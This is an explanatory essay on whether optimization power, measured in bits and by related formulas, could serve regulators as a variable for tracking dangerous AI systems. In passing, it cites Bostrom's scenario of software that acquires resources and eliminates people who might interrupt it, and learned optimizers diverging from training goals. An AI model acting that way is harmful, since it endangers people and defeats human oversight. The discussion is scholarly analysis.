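# Is optimization power the right variable for tracking dangerous AI systems?

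## What does it mean to track danger by how strongly a system optimizes?

AI safety researchers use "optimization" for any process that pushes the world toward some outcomes and away from others. Optimization power measures how strong the push is. Given a ranking of outcomes, it measures how unlikely a result at least as good would have been without the optimizer. For example, a shuffled deck of cards almost never comes out in order of suit and rank, but someone who sorts the deck gets that order every time. If that order is ranked highest, sorting the deck shows a lot of optimization power.

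Some researchers hold that an AI system is dangerous in proportion to its optimization power, whatever the system is made of. If they are right, optimization power is the obvious candidate for a tracking variable, meaning a quantity that governments and developers watch or limit because they expect it to rise with danger. At present they watch other quantities. The European Union's AI Act singles out models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, said that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Such quantities are proxies for what matters, which the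 researchers who link danger to optimization power claim is optimization power itself.

### The claim and the people who hold it

The view goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, warned that "Artificial Intelligence" was a misleading name for what he had in mind and that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, argued that the notion of a powerful optimization process is "necessary and sufficient" for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. If a machine's outputs break into computer networks, build new technology and kill everyone, it makes no difference to the victims whether the machine is really intelligent or merely mechanical. By contrast, a system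 with only a weak ability to steer the future cannot do much harm or much good.

The words "harm or benefit" matter in that sentence because power sets the size of a system's effect, while the outcomes it steers toward determine whether that effect is good or bad. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book on AI risk, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) compare two generals on opposite sides of a war, who can be equally skilled while pursuing opposite goals. So even by the account of people who track danger this way, getting from "powerful" to "dangerous" takes a further argument about where powerful systems are likely to steer.

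Dovetail, a small group that works on the mathematical theory of agents, takes a similar position. Alex Altair, who writes the group's wiki, says in *Defining optimization* that the danger of powerful AI "routes through their ability to strongly optimize their environment". This leaves open whether the danger grows in step with that ability. Elsewhere in the wiki, *Optimization* says that some optimization is dangerous and some is not, and in *Agents are dangerous* Altair says that an agent's danger depends on its capabilities and on whether its values fit with human ones.

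The claim could mean that harm at the largest scale requires strong optimization or, more strongly, that danger rises steadily with optimization power. The weaker version would be enough to justify a cap, because no system kept below the level required for such harm could cause it. It would not justify using optimization power to measure danger, because two systems above that level could have equal power and pose very different dangers.

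### Why look at effects instead of architecture?

A regulator could instead sort systems by architecture, meaning how their parts fit together. Yudkowsky and Soares reject classifying intelligence this way and compare it to engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles have very little in common inside, but people call them all engines because they all turn other kinds of energy into motion.

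Systems that work in very different ways can hit a narrow target. Natural selection keeps the chance mutations that happen to help, and over a few billion years it produced rabbits, though nothing in the process looks ahead. The chess program Stockfish checkmates any human, whatever moves the human plays. A language-model agent can write a program, run it, read the error messages and rewrite it until it works. Chance would almost never produce any of these results, and knowing the mechanism helps surprisingly little in predicting them. Yudkowsky points out that an opponent of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue could predict its victory far more easily than its moves.

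He recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he came to this view when he tried to write a science-fiction story about something like an "Outcome Pump", a physical effect across time that produces outcomes without thought or evolution. Until then, he had taken human-like minds as his starting point.

He also objects to measuring intelligence by a machine's memory and processing power, because those are resources the system uses. He defines intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used, so an inefficient process with vast resources can have as much optimization power as an efficient one with few. He ties harm to optimization power rather than to intelligence in this sense.

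Tracking danger by architecture would also work poorly in practice. Most leading general-purpose models share one basic design, the transformer, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a rule based on architecture would put a weak chatbot and a powerful agent in the same class. Recent capability gains have come increasingly from later stages of training and from extra computation during use, neither of which requires a new architecture.

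### How a model is made and how it acts

A machine learning model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that together turn an input into an output. Developers of language models begin with pretraining, in which they feed the model enormous amounts of text while an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. The objective is the score that the algorithm adjusts the weights to raise or lower. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the algorithm rewards some outputs and penalizes others, based on human ratings or automatic checks such as whether code runs. The result of this training is a policy, a mapping from what the system observes to what it does.

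Run time, or inference, is when someone uses the finished model. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, which takes more computation per answer. Developers turn a model into an agent by adding scaffolding, which is software that gives the model memory and tools such as a web browser, and runs it repeatedly until a task is done.

A policy can choose an action by search, generating several options, evaluating them against a criterion and choosing based on the results. Or it can use a learned heuristic, a response to certain situations that training has built in and that doesn't involve comparing options. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (Millidge, 2022) illustrates the difference with chess. A program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computation, whereas a network that maps positions directly to moves must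 first be trained on millions of games. Many systems combine the two. AlphaGo, for example, played Go using learned judgements about positions to guide its search.

### Four things called optimization

Disputes about optimization power often go wrong because the word "optimization" covers four things that can occur separately.

Training is one kind of optimization. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts a learning algorithm as an optimizer because it searches possible settings of the weights for ones that do better on the objective. The system it produces need not be an optimizer. The paper's example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a design that would, although the cap itself runs no search. An image classifier usually doesn't run one either. Optimization pressure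 is how hard a process such as training selects for something. It increases with more training, or with sampling many answers and keeping the best.

Search can also happen inside the trained model. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. By their definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure and cannot be settled from its behaviour alone. They compare training to evolution, which gave plants fixed responses and gave humans brains that plan. Planning lets people do things that evolution never selected for, like building computers, and things that count as failure by evolution's standard, like deciding not to have children. Whether trained models are optimizers in this sense is an empirical question.

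Millidge expects the difference between search and learned heuristics to matter for safety. With enough computation, a system that searches can behave quite unlike anything it has done before, while one that runs on learned heuristics will tend to stay near the behaviour in its training data. If he is right, two systems that have had identical effects so far could behave quite differently in future, which is a serious problem for anyone who proposes to ignore mechanism altogether.

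An agent working over many steps may carry out search even if the model inside it does not. For example, a coding agent might draft three repairs, run the tests on each and keep the one that passes. Each call to the model might use only learned heuristics, but the loop as a whole would still generate options, evaluate them and choose one. Millidge saw an early version of this in chain-of-thought prompting, which he described as drawing out a very basic planning ability, and he noted that text written in one pass can carry information into the next. An investigator examining only one pass at a time could miss the search.

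Optimization power measures a system's effect on the world, which is separate from whether the system runs an optimization algorithm. *Two senses of "optimizer"* (Skalse, 2019) contrasts two simple programs. A linear program solver finds the best solution to a set of equations and constraints. It optimizes intensely, but there is no reason to expect its output to push the outside world in any direction. A basic reinforcement-learning agent that looks up its next action in a table runs no optimization algorithm, yet it comes to push its environment steadily in one direction. Skalse objects that well-known arguments conflate the two. In *Superintelligence*, for instance, Nick Bostrom moves from software that searches very capably for a solution to software that acquires computing resources and eliminates people who might interrupt it, and Skalse could find no good argument for that step.

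Readers of the post suggested ways the separation between solving problems and steering the environment could fail. One argued that the separation is never complete, because every solver is a physical machine that acts on its surroundings. Skalse replied that how far it fails has to be checked case by case. Another reader suggested that training could alter a system from outside, so that a mere solver early in training later becomes something that steers its environment. The second argument is better because it at least names a process that could cause the change.

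The claim that optimization power tracks danger is about a system's effects. Much of the evidence is about training, internal search or the behaviour of agents in a loop, so it bears on the claim only with an extra premise connecting these to effects. For example, doubling the optimization pressure on a model in training does not automatically double its power over outcomes. Writers also disagree on the term, since Altair uses "optimization power" to mean optimization per unit of time, by analogy with power in physics, while Yudkowsky uses it to mean the total.

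### Five tests for a tracking variable

A good tracking variable should be one that people can define and measure before harm occurs. It should rise with danger, be comparable across systems and be hard to game. Most of these requirements are similar to those in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) for a metric that is useful to regulators. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that training compute, the total number of operations used in training, is currently the best first filter.

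Optimization power is hard to define. Altair concedes that no formal definition is generally accepted and describes some of the hard cases. Whatever a system did, one could insist it was optimizing for exactly that history, so a definition has to rule out such trivial targets. It also has to deal with the bottle cap, which sharply limits where the water can go but which hardly anyone would call an optimizer. Even a definition that settles in principle whether a system optimizes may give people no way to find out in practice.

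Optimization power is hard to measure in advance because it consists of a system's effects, which come only after the system acts. Yudkowsky concedes in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) that nobody will be able to calculate an exact figure for the vast majority of real-world problems, and he offers the idea as a gold standard for other methods to approximate. Developers can estimate training compute, by contrast, before they train anything.

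Heim and Koessler acknowledge that their own candidate, compute, is only indirectly related to risk. Compute correlates imperfectly with loss, as do loss with capabilities and capabilities with risk. Risk also depends on how many malicious actors there are, whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and how well institutions cope. A measure of steering ability would avoid the first two correlations, but it would still rely on the imperfect one between capabilities and risk.

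Some uses require a stricter comparison across systems than others. A legal threshold needs only a ranking. The phrase "in proportion" needs at least a scale on which equal steps mean equal amounts, as on a thermometer, and *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no such scale exists for AI capability. A system's measured power also depends on its surroundings. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Optimization* observed that he might be able to build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but on a desert island could probably build no more than a litter. Yudkowsky answered that this was one reason he spoke of optimization *processes*, since a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. That is reasonable as theory, but it leaves a regulator unsure how much of the measured power belongs to the AI system and how much to the tools and money around it.

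Heim and Koessler note that a developer might game a threshold by lowering a model's benchmark score while leaving the model about as capable as before. Cutting training compute, with the same methods, produces a weaker model. Better algorithms erode this advantage of compute over the years, but they regard that as ordinary progress, not evasion. They also want outsiders to be able to verify the figure. Compute providers can help with that, but verification is much harder for measures that require access to the model itself.

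Few quantities will do well on all five. Heim and Koessler find that metrics that are easier to measure often correlate less with risk. They suggest that a crude metric should trigger less burdensome and less definitive duties, such as notifying a regulator, while a more precise one can help decide which safeguards a developer must adopt.

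## How can optimization power be measured in bits?

The best-known measure comes from Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs a ranking of outcomes and a baseline distribution, meaning the probabilities the outcomes would have if the optimizer were absent. To score an outcome, add up the baseline probabilities of every outcome that ranks at least as high. The total is the chance of doing that well without the optimizer. Then take minus its logarithm to base 2:

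optimization power of *x* = −log₂(baseline probability of an outcome at least as good as *x*)

Suppose eight outcomes are equally likely and a system achieves the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the chance of doing as well was 1/4, and the system scores 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst none. If a robot tidies a room that had a 1 in 2048 chance of being tidy without it, the robot scores 11 bits, because 2048 is 2¹¹.

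Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the probabilities are so small. It would take far more than a trillion random shufflings of a book's letters to match Shakespeare. Logarithms also let us add the bits from independent achievements. If two robots each tidy a room like the one above, the chance that both rooms would have been tidy anyway is about 1 in 4 million, or 22 bits.

The measure also works when outcomes vary continuously. Altair's *Draft introduction to optimization* uses the example of numbers from 0 to 1, all equally likely, with lower numbers ranking higher. Any particular number has probability zero, but the chance of getting that number or a lower one is usually above zero, so the score is finite. Only an outcome of exactly 0 scores infinitely many bits, which Altair accepts because it would be infinitely surprising. For an action with an uncertain result, *Optimisation Measures*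 (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) averages the score over the outcomes the action might produce.

### The best of sixteen, measured three ways

Suppose someone samples 16 answers independently from a language model, with no tied scores, and keeps the one that scores highest. How many bits of optimization is that, compared with sampling a single answer?

*How to measure optimisation power* (Armstrong, 2012) quotes a rule of thumb from the LessWrong wiki: if it would take a million random tries to find a solution as good, the solution has log₂(1,000,000), or 19.9, bits of optimization. By this rule, the best of 16 random tries has log₂(16) = 4 bits, which is also the information needed to say which of the 16 answers was kept. Armstrong asked what "a million random tries" means exactly. The phrase needs to be made precise because the best of 16 is sometimes a one-in-a-thousand answer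 and sometimes a mediocre one.

KL divergence measures how far the selection has moved the whole distribution of answers. For each answer, take the logarithm of its probability after selection divided by its probability before, and then average over the answers that selection produces. To work this out, describe each answer by its percentile *u*, a number from 0 to 1, which for a single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of *n* answers falls below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*ⁿ. Its probability density is therefore *n u*ⁿ⁻¹, against a density of 1 before selection. The divergence is the average of ln(*n u*ⁿ⁻¹), which equals ln *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of ln *u*. For the best of *n*, ln *u* averages −1/*n*, so the result is

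KL divergence = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and a nat is about 1.44 bits. For 16 answers it comes to 1.84 nats, or about 2.65 bits. This average is below log₂ 16 = 4 bits because selection multiplies an answer's probability by 16 only at the very top of the range, and by less everywhere else. For the same reason, the average is below log₂ *n* whenever there is more than one answer to choose from.

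Yudkowsky's measure gives a third figure, which is minus the logarithm of 1 − *u*, the share of answers at least as good as the winner. For a single random answer, this score in nats has an exponential distribution with an average of 1, like the lifetime of a light bulb that is equally likely to fail at any moment. The best of 16 scores then corresponds to the time until the last of 16 bulbs fails. On average, the first failure takes 1/16 of a bulb's average lifetime, the next takes a further 1/15, and so on until the last bulb, which takes one full lifetime more. The expected score for the best of *n* answers is therefore the harmonic number *H*ₙ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n*, divided by ln 2 to convert nats to bits. For 16 answers, that is 3.38/0.693, or about 4.88 bits.

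This is above 4 partly because lucky draws score very high on a logarithmic scale. On average, 1/17 of the distribution lies above the winner, and log₂(17) is only 4.09, but averaging the logarithms gives a larger number than taking the logarithm of the average. Even without any selection, a single random answer scores 1.44 bits on average, although its KL divergence from the baseline is zero.

| Answers sampled | log₂ *n* | KL divergence | Yudkowsky's measure, on average |
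|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.65 | 4.88 |
| 256 | 8 | 6.56 | 8.84 |

Once *n* is large, every doubling of the sample adds about one bit on all three measures. They therefore give nearly the same figure for how much more selection one process applies than another, but they start from different zero points. A figure in bits means little without its formula. Researchers use the KL formula when they plot overoptimization, where optimizing a proxy too far makes results on the real goal worse.

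### What would have happened anyway?

The robot's 11 bits come entirely from the 1 in 2048 probability. If the room's owner had an even chance of tidying it, the same robot doing the same work would score 1 bit.

Yudkowsky's simplest version counts the possible outcomes without using probabilities. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the result seems to depend mostly on the size of the problem space. For example, a program that has to print the smallest number it can might print 0. It scores about 33 bits if the printer has room for ten digits and about 66 if there is room for twenty, although the task is no harder. Counting can also give everyone an enormous score for something they did nothing to bring about. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* pointed out that the goal on which a person scores highest would tend to be keeping the laws of physics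 in force.

A baseline distribution solves the physics problem, since violations of physical law have no chance of happening with or without the person, so preventing them counts for zero bits. But someone has to supply that distribution. Yudkowsky gave the example of a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he can predict that they will arrive. The natural baseline has the friend turning at random at each junction. The essay *Meaning and Agency*, quoted by a reader of *Optimisation Measures*, objects that Yudkowsky doesn't believe this baseline, because he expects to reach the airport whichever turns the friend takes. To construct it, he has to forget that the friend is trying to get there while keeping everything else he knows. Doing that in general seems to require already knowing where the agent is. On this view, the measure can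 only check agents that someone has already found.

Knowing exactly how the robot works doesn't reduce its optimization power, because the probability in the formula is the chance of a tidy room *without* the robot. Learning that the room would certainly have stayed messy raises the score. Some critics go further and say that probabilities exist only in an observer's mind, but they misread the formula if they conclude that the robot has no optimization power for someone who expects it to tidy the room. Researchers can also measure optimization power by experiment, setting up the same messy room many times, sometimes with the robot and sometimes without. This works well for robots and rooms, but much less well for a system that acts once on a whole economy.

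### Two buttons and a switch

Suppose a person can press one of two buttons. One produces the best possible world by their own standards, and the other produces a taco. Both take the same effort to press, but the first scores vastly more bits. Critics find this odd, and it is another case where measured power depends on a system's surroundings.

How improbable the result is again depends on the baseline. If nobody would otherwise press a button, pressing the one for the best world produces something that would almost never have happened. If someone would otherwise press a button at random, choosing the better one counts as exactly 1 bit, and the rest of the credit belongs to whoever built the buttons. So the measure can separate a system from its surroundings only if the baseline removes the system and keeps the surroundings fixed. For an AI agent, that would mean comparing it with something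 else in the same place, with the same tools and permissions.

The measure also doesn't capture how much better one outcome is than another, because a ranking doesn't contain that information. In *How to measure optimisation power*, Armstrong describes an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. He writes that such an AI "is not one to fear". Commenters replied that this result comes from the problem rather than from a flaw in the measure. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, one bit of optimization is enough to reach that level, and another hundred bits add little.

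That reply is a fair defense of the measure, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use bits to track danger. *Measuring Optimization Power* gives a more extreme example, in which a single switch decides whether the world is saved or destroyed, and nobody knows which way it is set. Forcing the switch to one setting takes 1 bit of optimization, which is less than tidying a room takes.

### Is it a p-value?

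Yudkowsky says that a highly optimized event is strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter objected that this repeats the mistake behind p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if only chance is at work, and Yudkowsky's measure is minus the logarithm of such a probability. Judging whether an optimizer is present requires comparing how likely the actual result is with an optimizer and without one. For example, if any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence *against* an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1024 tries.

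The objection is correct about detecting optimizers, although, as the commenter conceded, the measure does work as evidence of one if an optimizer is equally likely to achieve any number of bits. The objection is also weaker if the measure is used only to quantify optimization, after something else has established that there was an optimizer.

The measure also needs to exclude trivial targets. Otherwise, someone could flip a coin 30 times, declare that the exact sequence was the goal, and credit the coin with 30 bits. Yudkowsky requires that describing the supposed goal and the optimizer's power shorten the total description of what happens, including what happens next. The coin fails this test because naming the sequence takes as long as listing the flips. Later measures include a way to infer goals in the definition.

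### Power is not effort

A different commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined two landscapes of the same size, one with a single hill and the other with many peaks. A climber that reaches the highest point scores the same number of bits in each, although the landscape with many peaks seems to need a better climber. Yudkowsky answered that this is a question about effort, which depends on the search method. He added that a problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another, and that chess might look pointless to a mind far beyond the human level because a short program solves it.

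Another pair of problems shows the same gap more clearly. The first is to find a *y* such that *x* + *y* = *z*, given *x* and *z*. The second is to set each variable in a long logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* noted that one can choose the sizes of the problems so that a random guess has the same chance of solving either. The two solutions then score the same number of bits, even though any calculator can do the subtraction and nobody knows an efficient way to solve every problem of the second kind.

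Effort is close to what AI researchers call optimization pressure. In the example of the 16 answers, effort is the number of answers sampled. Sampling 256 answers instead of 16 takes sixteen times the effort and adds about 4 bits. A better search method could gain the same bits with much less effort, so effort is a poor guide to power unless the method stays the same. Power is also a poor guide to how capable a system would be at a harder task.

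The measure doesn't count resources directly, and one critic objected that it therefore gives a top score to exhaustive search, which tries every option and needs no cleverness. Armstrong replied that time limits affect the score through the results. If an AI will be destroyed after a year unless it has produced something, and it spends the year on an exhaustive search without finishing, it scores zero. The score therefore applies to a particular system with particular hardware and a particular deadline, rather than to an algorithm alone. This is mostly an advantage for tracking danger, since deployed systems are the ones that do harm, but the score goes out of date whenever the hardware improves.

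### Bringing in how much outcomes matter

The obvious repair for the switch is to replace the ranking with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The gaps between the numbers show which gambles an agent would accept. As with temperature, the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding ten to all of them doesn't change the agent's choices.

In 2023 MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a measure that would use utilities and still come out in bits. They hoped to make optimization measurable, as Claude Shannon had done for information, which had been a vague idea before him. They first calculated the share of the baseline's expected utility, counted up from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and took minus the logarithm of that share. The resulting score depends on the worst outcome even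 if it could never happen, and a bad enough impossible outcome removes the effect of utilities altogether. *Optimisation Measures* mistakenly says that making this outcome bad enough can push the score as low as one likes. If three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4, for example, achieving the best scores 0.81 bits. Adding an impossible outcome worth minus a million raises the score to 1.58 bits, which is what Yudkowsky's original measure gives.

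They also considered an idea from John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents. He showed how to convert any utility function into a probability distribution so that raising expected utility is the same as shortening a description in bits. But each extra bit is just an extra unit of utility, so doubling every utility doubles the score.

*Optimisation Measures* then set out what a good measure should do. Its inputs are the baseline distribution, the distribution of outcomes that an action produces and a utility function. The requirements are:

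- Continuity. A small change in the inputs makes only a small change in the score.
- Invariance under positive scaling. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number makes no difference.
- Invariance under translation. Adding the same number to every utility makes no difference.
- Zero for unchanged expected utility. An action that leaves expected utility where it was scores nothing.
- Strict monotonicity. An action with higher expected utility scores more.
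- Convex-linearity. If an agent picks between two actions by a weighted coin flip, the score is the weighted average of the two scores.
- Interesting and not weird. The measure should give insights that utility functions don't already give, and it should not be brittle in the way the impossible outcome exposed.

The first six requirements determine the score except for its unit. Convex-linearity means that the score is the average, over the outcomes an action might produce, of some number attached to each outcome. Strict monotonicity means that those numbers must put all gambles in the same order as the original utilities do. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that two sets of numbers can do this only if they differ only in their zero and unit, so the numbers are the original utilities with a possibly different zero and unit. The requirement about unchanged expected utility then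 sets the zero at the baseline's average. To set the unit, one could, for example, divide the gain in expected utility by the difference in utility between two fixed outcomes. The resulting score satisfies all six requirements, but it is just expected utility again, so it isn't interesting.

According to the post, this shows that the requirements can't all hold at once, but the proof covers only the first six because nobody has defined "interesting" mathematically. The post calls the result "moderately strong evidence" and allows that a subtler choice of unit might still be fruitful. The main difficulty for tracking danger is the lack of a natural unit. Two systems with different goals have different utility functions, and the mathematics provides no way to convert one system's utility into the other's.

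Yudkowsky's measure satisfies convex-linearity and both kinds of invariance, but it fails continuity, the zero condition and monotonicity. To see why it fails monotonicity, take the three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4 again. An action that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gets the best or the worst outcome on a coin flip has an expected utility of only 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

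Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up convex-linearity. His proposal starts with a measure of disturbance, such as KL divergence, that captures how much an action changes the probabilities of outcomes, whether for better or worse. The optimization in an action is then the smallest disturbance that could have raised expected utility at least as far. Someone who makes huge changes for a small gain gets credit only for the small change that would have been enough. With a matching rule for losses, the proposal meets the first five requirements. However, KL divergence depends on the order in which one compares the two distributions. The post puts the baseline first, so a robot that makes the room tidy with complete certainty scores infinitely many bits, rather than the 11 it would score with the order reversed.

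One reader questioned the requirements. Suppose someone wants to maximize their income and could either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint for less money and get away with it. Under strict monotonicity, the robbery counts as less optimization, though it is surely harder to pull off. Someone replied that perhaps only useful optimization deserves credit. That is a reasonable choice for a theory of rational action, but it is awkward for tracking danger, because we would want the measure to pick up the robbery.

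### How far can observation raise optimization?

A system can usually steer better if it can observe what it is doing. Wentworth conjectured that *N* extra bits of observation allow at most *N* extra bits of optimization. He measured optimization by how many different outcomes a system can bring about on demand. The test is to give the system a random goal, let it act, and see how much of the goal someone could work out from the result.

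The conjecture holds in simple cases. Suppose the result is 0 if the system's action matches a random bit and 1 if it doesn't. The system has no control over the result if it can't see the bit and complete control if it can, so one bit of observation yields one bit of optimization.

In general the conjecture is false. dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, explains why with a password example. Suppose the world copies a message into a target location only if the message comes with the right password. With a 50-bit password and a million-bit message, a system that has to guess gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, while one that knows the password gets all million through. Even knowing a one-bit password roughly doubles what gets through, because a guesser succeeds half the time. The gain has no upper limit. Bank account passwords and nuclear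 launch codes work the same way.

dr s traces the source of the extra power in a toy world made of a string of bits. The laws of this world are reversible, as the laws of physics are at the smallest scale, so nothing can erase information. A lock that compares two bits and moves a third must use up "fuel", a supply of bits already set to known values. The person with the password adds very little optimization, because most of it was already in the lock and the fuel, as it was in the two buttons.

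There is a true theorem close to the conjecture. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measured control by how much it reduces entropy, which is uncertainty about a system's state in bits. Call the initial state *X*, the controller's action *A* and the final state *Y*. A blind controller chooses its action without any information about *X*, although it may choose at random. A sighted controller's action depends on *X*, and the mutual information *I*(*X*;*A*) is the number of bits that someone could learn about the state by seeing the action. The theorem says that

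*H*(*X*) − *H*(*Y*) ≤ Δ*H*blind + *I*(*X*;*A*)

where *H* is entropy and Δ*H*blind is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind controller could achieve. Each bit of information therefore buys at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond that maximum. For example, suppose a controller can either leave a random bit alone or flip it. Acting blind, it can't make the bit any more predictable. If it can see the bit, it can always set it to 0, so one bit of information removes one bit of entropy and the two sides of the inequality are equal.

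As *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* explains, the blind maximum is taken over every blind controller *and* every possible initial distribution, not just the distribution the sighted controller faces. This is because the proof uses an observation from Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, that a sighted controller is equivalent to a collection of blind ones. Whenever the sighted controller chooses a particular action, it does just what a blind controller that always took that action would do, but with a different distribution of initial states. So on average, given the action, entropy can't fall by more than the blind maximum. Sorting the initial states by action accounts for the remaining term, *I*(*X*;*A*).

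Without the condition, the inequality can fail. For example, a system's state might be one of 32 five-bit strings. If the controller enters the matching string, the state becomes 00000, and otherwise it becomes one of the other 31 strings at random. If the initial state is one of two equally likely strings, a controller that sees which one it is removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. A blind controller adds at least about 2.5 bits from the same start, because it guesses wrong half the time and makes the state random. Using −2.5 bits as the blind maximum would limit the entropy reduction to about −1.5 bits, but the controller that sees the string removes 1 bit. Over all initial distributions, however, the blind maximum is zero, so the limit is 1 bit and the theorem holds.

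The theorem also limits only the total reduction in entropy, not the reduction from each observed bit. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* uses a gentler version of the game, in which a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged and all 32 strings are equally likely at the start. The best blind strategy reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 4.94. Seeing one bit of the string can reduce it to 4.85, seeing two to 4.64, and seeing four to 2.83. Seeing the fifth bit removes the remaining 2.83 bits of entropy, which the theorem permits because the earlier bits removed so much less than it allowed.

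The password example is consistent with the theorem for a similar reason. The blind maximum covers all possible initial distributions, including one in which the password is always the one the blind controller enters. It therefore already includes everything the lock can do, so the theorem puts no useful limit on how much a controller can gain by learning the password.

The theorem also implies that if a controller reduces entropy by more than the blind maximum, its actions must carry at least as many bits of information about its surroundings as the excess. *Do-Divergence* proves a related bound for Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts the molecules of a gas by opening and closing a tiny door. If the sorting removes *n* bits of entropy, the demon's actions must share at least *n* bits of information with its observations. Having information doesn't guarantee a reduction in entropy,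 though. In the game above, a player who sees the whole string and always enters its opposite has five bits of information but removes no entropy.

A controller can also reduce entropy without producing the desired outcome. Touchette and Lloyd call the ability to limit entropy a prerequisite for control, but say that control requires more. A controller that reliably forces a system into its worst state removes as much uncertainty as one that reliably forces it into its best. A 2026 extension addresses this by using KL divergence to measure how close the result comes to a goal distribution. It gives a similar bound with an added correction term, but applying it still requires knowing the goal.

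## Can optimization be measured when the goal is unknown?

Yudkowsky's measure and similar ones require someone to supply a ranking of outcomes. This is easy for a robot that tidies rooms. It is harder for a trained AI system, because developers choose what training rewards but can't reliably tell what the trained system steers toward. They could infer a goal from its behaviour, but any behaviour is optimal for some goal, just as anyone can name a target that matches a sequence of coin flips after seeing it.

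Researchers have tried two ways to measure optimization without knowing the goal. Some define optimization by how a physical system behaves, especially when something disturbs it. Others score a policy by how well a goal explains it, with some rule that excludes goals invented to fit the policy.

### Systems that recover from disturbance

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any state in a large set toward a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint calls the large set the basin of attraction.

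One of the examples is a short program that finds the square root of 2. It starts from a guess of 1 and repeatedly takes a small step in whichever direction brings the square of the guess closer to 2. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it still ends at 1.41421356, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. Flint says any number would work in place of 3, but a negative one would send this program to −1.41421356. A team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint is also an optimizing system. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day.

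Billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system. They always come to rest, but moving one ball while they are bouncing changes where they stop. A satellite isn't one either, because after a nudge it has no tendency to return to its old orbit.

Flint's test rules out goals invented after the fact. Someone could claim that the final arrangement of the billiard balls was the goal all along, but after the slightest push the balls would end up in a different arrangement. The test depends on what a system would do in situations that didn't arise, whereas Yudkowsky's measure depends on how improbable the result was. Flint also treats the builders, the bricks and the site as one system, without first dividing it into an optimizer and the thing it optimizes.

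Optimization in this sense comes in degrees. A ball placed anywhere in a valley rolls to the bottom unless a barrier stops it. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system withstand more kinds of disturbance, because the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. But the system is also fragile in a new way, because changing a single bit in the robot's memory might disable it. A different tiny change might make the robot carry the ball to the highest point instead. Flint calls this ability to be redirected by a small change "retargetability". The ball alone lacks it, and retargeting a tree would require editing the genes in all its cells at once. Computer-controlled systems tend to have it, which is a reason not to infer what outcome such a system will steer toward from how robustly it steers.

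Flint's definition covers trees and balls in valleys, so it picks out far more than dangerous systems. *Defining optimization* accepts a similar consequence and treats agents as the more interesting kind of optimizer. The bigger difficulty for tracking is that robustness depends on both which disturbances a system can absorb and how large they can be, so it isn't a single number. Flint gives no rule for weighing a missing wall against a corrupted line of code.

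### The bottle cap and the liver

Many definitions say that a system optimizes something to the extent that there is much more of it than there would be if the system were absent or did something random. Daniel Filan gives two counterexamples in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*. A bottle cap makes water far more likely to stay in the bottle, but the cap isn't an optimizer. Filan's liver keeps him alive to earn money, so his bank balance is much higher than it would be without a liver, but it would be absurd to say that the liver is optimizing his bank balance.

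Filan concedes that the cap isn't a counterexample to Yudkowsky's full definition, because "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description of it than any that treats it as an optimizer. He is uneasy about relying on this, since an optimizer could pursue its goal badly, in complicated ways that are easy to predict from its code. The liver is the harder case because it is too complicated for such a short description.

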